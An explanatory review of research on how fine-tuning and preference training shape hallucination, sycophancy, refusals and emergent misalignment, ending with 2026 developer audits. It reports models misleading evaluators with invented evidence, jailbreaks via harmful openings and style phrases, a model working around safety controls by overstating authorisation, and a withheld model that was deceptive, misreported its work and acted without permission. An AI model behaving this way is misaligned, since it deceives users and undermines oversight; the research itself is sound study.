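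The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had barely lowered its accuracy. As the model learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. With half the training facts unknown, its accuracy was 43.0 percent at the best stopping point and 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

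In another version, the team replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 "I don't know" responses, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model that always answered. The model that always answered scores higher when only right answers count, but if each error lost a point, it would score −14 and the more cautious model about +14.

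Gekhman and colleagues agree with LIMA that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, but they reject the idea that tuning teaches only style. The model scored 40.5 percent after training on facts it already knew perfectly and 43.6 percent after training on facts it only sometimes got right. Both sets had the same format, so the choice of facts affected how well the model used its knowledge.

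*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. To prevent this drop, the team used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving its next-token probabilities away from those of a copy saved after one pass through known facts. This reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

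The errors could mean that the model had learned to bluff, or that learning new facts had damaged its existing knowledge. The researchers tested this by teaching the model invented facts about places. Learning that a place with a city-like name, such as "Bergadena", is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about places named with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", caused almost no errors, even when the model learned a million of them. In both cases the model had to assert something unfamiliar, so damage to its knowledge of similar facts explains the errors better than a habit of bluffing does. If that explanation is right, the model mainly became less accurate rather than less honest.

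They also tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca.

| Training | AlpacaEval preference rate | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Only the attention layers | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard tuning raised the preference rate by nearly 12 points but slightly lowered factual accuracy. The judge also preferred standard tuning to tuning only the attention layers, although standard tuning left the model 6.5 points less accurate. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team measured preference after four passes and accuracy at the end of training. Self-distillation improved both measures, so developers don't have to trade one for the other.

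A small dataset contains few new facts, but developers may train a model on them many times. LIMA's five to ten passes happen to match the best stopping range in the 2024 experiment, but the data and models were too different for this to be reassuring. Experts could leave out facts the model doesn't know, or write "I don't know" for them, but they would have to test the base model first, and answers written for one model might be wrong for another. Both studies measured short factual answers, so the size of the effect in long expert explanations is uncertain.

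### Errors that convince evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines how preference training affects a model's wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a program.

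Reinforcement learning raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points in three experiments but barely changed how often the model was right. When the reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent after. With a reward model made for the task, the figure rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained models invented evidence and attributed it to the story, or wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

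Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models did not receive the story, so they couldn't check answers against it. The model being trained received only a short piece of the story, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

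Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used Arena votes, but they used a newer Llama model, included the full story and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they again withheld most of the story but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the paper does not mention this.

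The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary preference training. The experiment is better evidence about the narrower case in which neither the model nor the reward has access to the information needed to check an answer. This may still happen when raters judge answers to questions they do not understand.

LIMA avoided this kind of pressure because its developers used no preference optimization. But imitating experts can also produce convincing errors. In the story task, after the model had learned to copy human-written answers and arguments but before reinforcement learning began, evaluators accepted more than 40 percent of its wrong answers. A small dataset could reduce this risk by including examples in which an expert says there is too little evidence.

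### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 made user ratings an obvious possible cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training.

Three tests measured sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when given increasingly forceful rebuttals. In a test by Perez and colleagues, the model reads a description of a user's background and opinions, then chooses between two positions. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. Higher figures in the table mean more sycophancy.

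| Test | Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
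| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Instruction tuning had larger but mixed effects. It raised social sycophancy by 27 to 35 points and agreement with opinions by 8 to 20, but made the models 8 to 18 points less likely to abandon a correct answer. The preference optimization result does not rule out OpenAI's user ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because these models were small and their developers used different preference data.

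Some of this sycophancy is a matter of style, because ELEPHANT counts parts of an assistant's usual manner, such as emotional validation. Yang and colleagues also compared training datasets with each model's internal pattern for sycophancy. For every model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most were instruction-tuning sets. They call this result suggestive, not proof of cause. If it holds for smaller sets, a thousand examples in one warm, agreeable voice could teach sycophancy without any preference training.

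Other measurements vary widely. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of answers, averaged over ten models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 27B agreed with the user's philosophical opinion 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84 percent. Gemma also strongly favoured whichever option came first. The researchers showed every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would agree with the user 50 percent of the time. Gemma's lower figure may therefore reflect its bias toward the first option as much as independence from the user's opinion.

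*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another test, SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure. None of these results by itself shows dishonesty. A model may change its answer because it has become unsure, or agree with an opinion because it has none of its own. To detect a lie, researchers would also have to ask the same question neutrally, as MASK does.

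### What an instruction-following score could reveal

Instruction-following tests could capture one part of honesty fairly easily. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A benchmark with known answers could score this as a failure to follow an instruction, if it also gave credit for abstaining when the model didn't have the answer.

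AlpacaEval and IFEval scores are almost no use for judging whether a model is lying, because neither test checks what the model says when asked neutrally. A higher score can accompany either more honesty or less, since a model that writes a false press release on request may score better than one that objects.

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that no single test is meant to cover honesty, so failing to measure it is not a flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lists assessments of honesty alongside tests of capability.

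This is a fair defence of the tests, but not of developers who present a high win rate as evidence of general alignment. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that adding honesty tests is enough while most benchmarks developers compete on still reward guessing. They would rather change how those benchmarks are scored, so that a model could not rank higher on the main leaderboards by guessing instead of expressing uncertainty.

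## Tests of safety and conduct

An honest model can still do harm, for instance by giving accurate instructions to someone who plans to misuse them. Safety tests check whether a model declines dangerous requests. Some also check how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

### Thirty prompts

The LIMA paper includes a small safety test. Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that partly or fully refused them and explained why. LIMA then answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to answer unsafely when a request only implied its harmful purpose.

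With so few prompts, these percentages are very uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence range for the rate of safe answers of 63 to 90 percent on all 30 prompts and 31 to 83 percent on the 10 malicious ones. Even 30 safe answers out of 30 would have been compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent, and showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 prompts without a failure. These calculations also assume that the prompts were a random sample of sensitive requests, which they were not.

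The paper does not compare LIMA with a version trained without the 13 examples, so the test doesn't show how much they helped. A few examples can apparently make a model much safer on direct requests, since the URIAL prompt, which has only one sample refusal, greatly raised a base model's safety grade.

### The first words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests why refusals are so easy to produce. The researchers gave models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, and Meta's chat version to practically none. The chat version began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1 percent.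 The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing rarely go on to help.

The team then compared the chat and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, much as the token-shift analysis had found for ordinary prompts. This matters because the probability of a harmful answer is

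P(opening) × P(rest | opening).

Suppose the base model has a 0.5 probability of beginning a harmful answer and a 0.8 probability of completing it once it has begun, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0008. The model then looks safe in an ordinary test, but if anything gets it to begin the harmful answer, it is as likely to complete it as the base model was.

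Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the usual training methods. The sample answers that experts write don't start by helping with a dangerous request and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

To supply the missing examples, they trained the Llama-2-7B chat model further on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary prompts and the model's own earlier answers to them. Under several kinds of attack, the original model gave harmful answers in 37 to 84 percent of cases, and the retrained one in 1 to 19 percent. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen a slight loss.

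So a small dataset greatly improved safety, as one might expect from LIMA's corollary. But the model had already been through Meta's safety training, and nobody curating good answers would naturally include examples like those 256.

Later training can also weaken refusals, even when the new data is harmless. After Qi and colleagues tuned the Llama chat model to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. Limiting how far training could change the first five tokens of each response kept the rate at 3.2 percent and barely reduced summary quality. Google's Gemma model had little change in its rate even without this limit.

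Huang and colleagues predict that uniform training data makes safety training easier to reverse. In a simplified case of their theory, the force of the reversal grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens in aligned answers. This sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten opening words. Their safety experiments were consistent with this prediction. Curators who want consistent refusals may therefore do better to keep the tone the same and vary the wording.

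Safety training can affect more than the opening words of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard DPO, with a similar improvement well after the opening words.

### Harmful requests in a familiar style

Refusals can also depend on how a user words a request. A style phrase such as "create a list of" doesn't make a harmful request any safer, but it can affect whether a model complies. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, used GPT-4o to remove such phrases from 2,134 harmful requests in seven safety benchmarks, then compared how often 36 tuned models complied with each version. Thirty-two complied more often when the request included the style phrase. The increase tended to be larger in models that put more attention on the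 style phrase than on the harmful subject (a rank correlation of 0.46), but it had no significant relation to a model's size or release date.

However, removing the phrase can change more than style, because it sometimes leaves only the name of a dangerous thing, which a model may not treat as a request. Xiao and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in a separate controlled test with style phrases they had added themselves.

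Their training experiment is better evidence about small datasets. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples, the same number LIMA used. Every user asked for a list in one version and a poem in another. Each tuned model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style it was trained on. Mixing in examples without a style phrase reduced the increase. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate the style with harmless intentions.

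LIMA's data differed in that its prompts were varied, though its answers had a uniform style. The result is a warning mainly for developers who collect many examples of one kind of request.

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, which adds a small amount of safety data with the same mix of styles as the rest of the training set. They compared it with five other defences, using three models, six styles and two real instruction datasets. All the methods adapted the models to the new styles about equally well, as measured by AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, but only SafeStyle fully preserved safety.

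### Bad code and broader misconduct

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

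*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered.

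Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 requests and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

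Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious errors, and people reviewing a dataset are more likely to miss the subtle ones. But every answer in these datasets was wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, the outcome depended on the share of wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues saw similar results in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so emergent misalignment is also not just a loss of that training.

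### A new lesson or an old character

One reading of these experiments is that a small dataset can teach much more than format. The correct and incorrect advice had the same question-and-answer form, so format can't explain why only the incorrect advice made the model malicious. If so, LIMA's account of what alignment teaches is wrong, or at least far too narrow.

The other reading is that pretraining had already given the model many characters to imitate, some of them malicious, and the bad answers merely selected one. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this when they used a sparse autoencoder, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, to identify features in the model's internal activity. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned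 versions. Some misaligned reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

The change also took little information to cause or reverse, which favours selection. Reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment although the model received only a score for each answer and no sample answers to copy. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Two hundred examples seem too few to teach a model good conduct from scratch, but they could plausibly return it to a character it already had.

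Nadaf tested whether the internal structure linked to misaligned answers exists before a model is trained on harmful data. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal activity. Blocking this pattern throughout training on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. About 82 percent of the pattern did not overlap with a comparable pattern for writing style, so it mostly reflected something other than tone.

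The experiment has serious limits. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model, so the pattern may come from post-training instead of pretraining. In his own training runs, code framed as educational led to misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the insecure code, so these answers did not show the contrast that Betley's team had found.

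Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found evidence that such features originate in pretraining, tracing them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did. This may be because only the synthetic data shows the assistant itself behaving badly.

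*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, which would make selection only part of the explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted its later scores.

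LIMA may be right that a model's behaviors come mostly from pretraining, but wrong that alignment selects only a set of formats. Alignment may instead select a character, which is more than surface style because it affects what advice the model gives and whose interests it serves. If a thousand good examples can bring out a helpful assistant, a few thousand bad ones may bring out a harmful one.

A test like LIMA's could miss this change, because such models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

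### Safety scores that follow capability

A good chat score may reflect greater capability rather than alignment or style. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability.

The researchers collected results from 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation across all the tests, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. If four models ranked A, B, C, D on capability and A, C, B, D on safety, the correlation would be 0.8.

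| Test | What it scores | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | chat answers, graded by a model | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer given in the story | social bias | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between chat answers | 0.62 |
| BBQ, ambiguous stories | social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
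| Sycophancy | resisting the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A higher score always means safer behavior, so the negative figure for sycophancy means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The capability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. MT-Bench, a standard test of alignment in the modest sense, therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as capability tests typically correlated with each other.

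The results suggest that recognizing what is right differs from doing it. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize moral considerations, and more capable models do better on it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure conduct, which did not improve with capability. MASK, which scores accuracy and honesty separately, later showed a similar difference.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. On MMLU, it correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201. BBQ has two sets of questions with opposite results, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting the set that tracks capability as a safety metric.

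These correlations do not prove that the chat benchmarks measure only capability. Squaring them suggests that capability accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in models' ranks on MT-Bench and 39 percent on Chatbot Arena, so style could account for much of the rest. Developers with large computing budgets may also spend more on post-training, which could make capability and chat scores rise together. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for newer ones.

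A defender of the chat benchmarks could add that a capable model is more helpful, and helpfulness is part of alignment as Askell and colleagues define it. Ren and colleagues object specifically to developers presenting gains from a larger model as progress in safety. They recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, but note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

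### What developers test in 2026

By 2026, some developers were reporting alignment evidence very different from a chat score. In Anthropic's May 2026 system card, the document published with a new model, the primary behavioral evidence for alignment includes reports from people who tried the model, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, a review of its training data and an automated behavioral audit. Another Anthropic card has separate audit headings for cooperation with misuse, inappropriate uncooperativeness and misleading users.

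*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model. In each session, an investigator model plays the user, simulates the results of any tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the tested model's behavior on about 30 dimensions. If 2,300 independent sessions produced no failures, the failure rate would probably be below about 0.13 percent, whereas a perfect score on LIMA's 30 prompts would only suggest a rate below about 10 percent. But the audit's sessions aren't independent, because they share scenarios, and the investigator looks for failures, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

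The audit can rank models, but a single ranking doesn't show how they differ across kinds of misconduct. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily with misuse, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A fixed list of prompts would probably not have revealed these cases.

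Audits have the same problem of construct validity as chat scores. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognizes a test. This matters because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. The post also objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, and that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. It argues that the methods don't justify some of the card's confidence, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

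Alignment tests can affect whether a developer releases a model. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

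The Journal's article, which Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In this case, alignment test results did not simply follow capability. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Users who saw only the finished work might well have preferred the new model.

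OpenAI stopped a release this time because of alignment results, whereas it had relied on a favourable user trial for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. Neither news report gives test scores or the number of cases, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor, or whether earlier releases would have passed the same tests.
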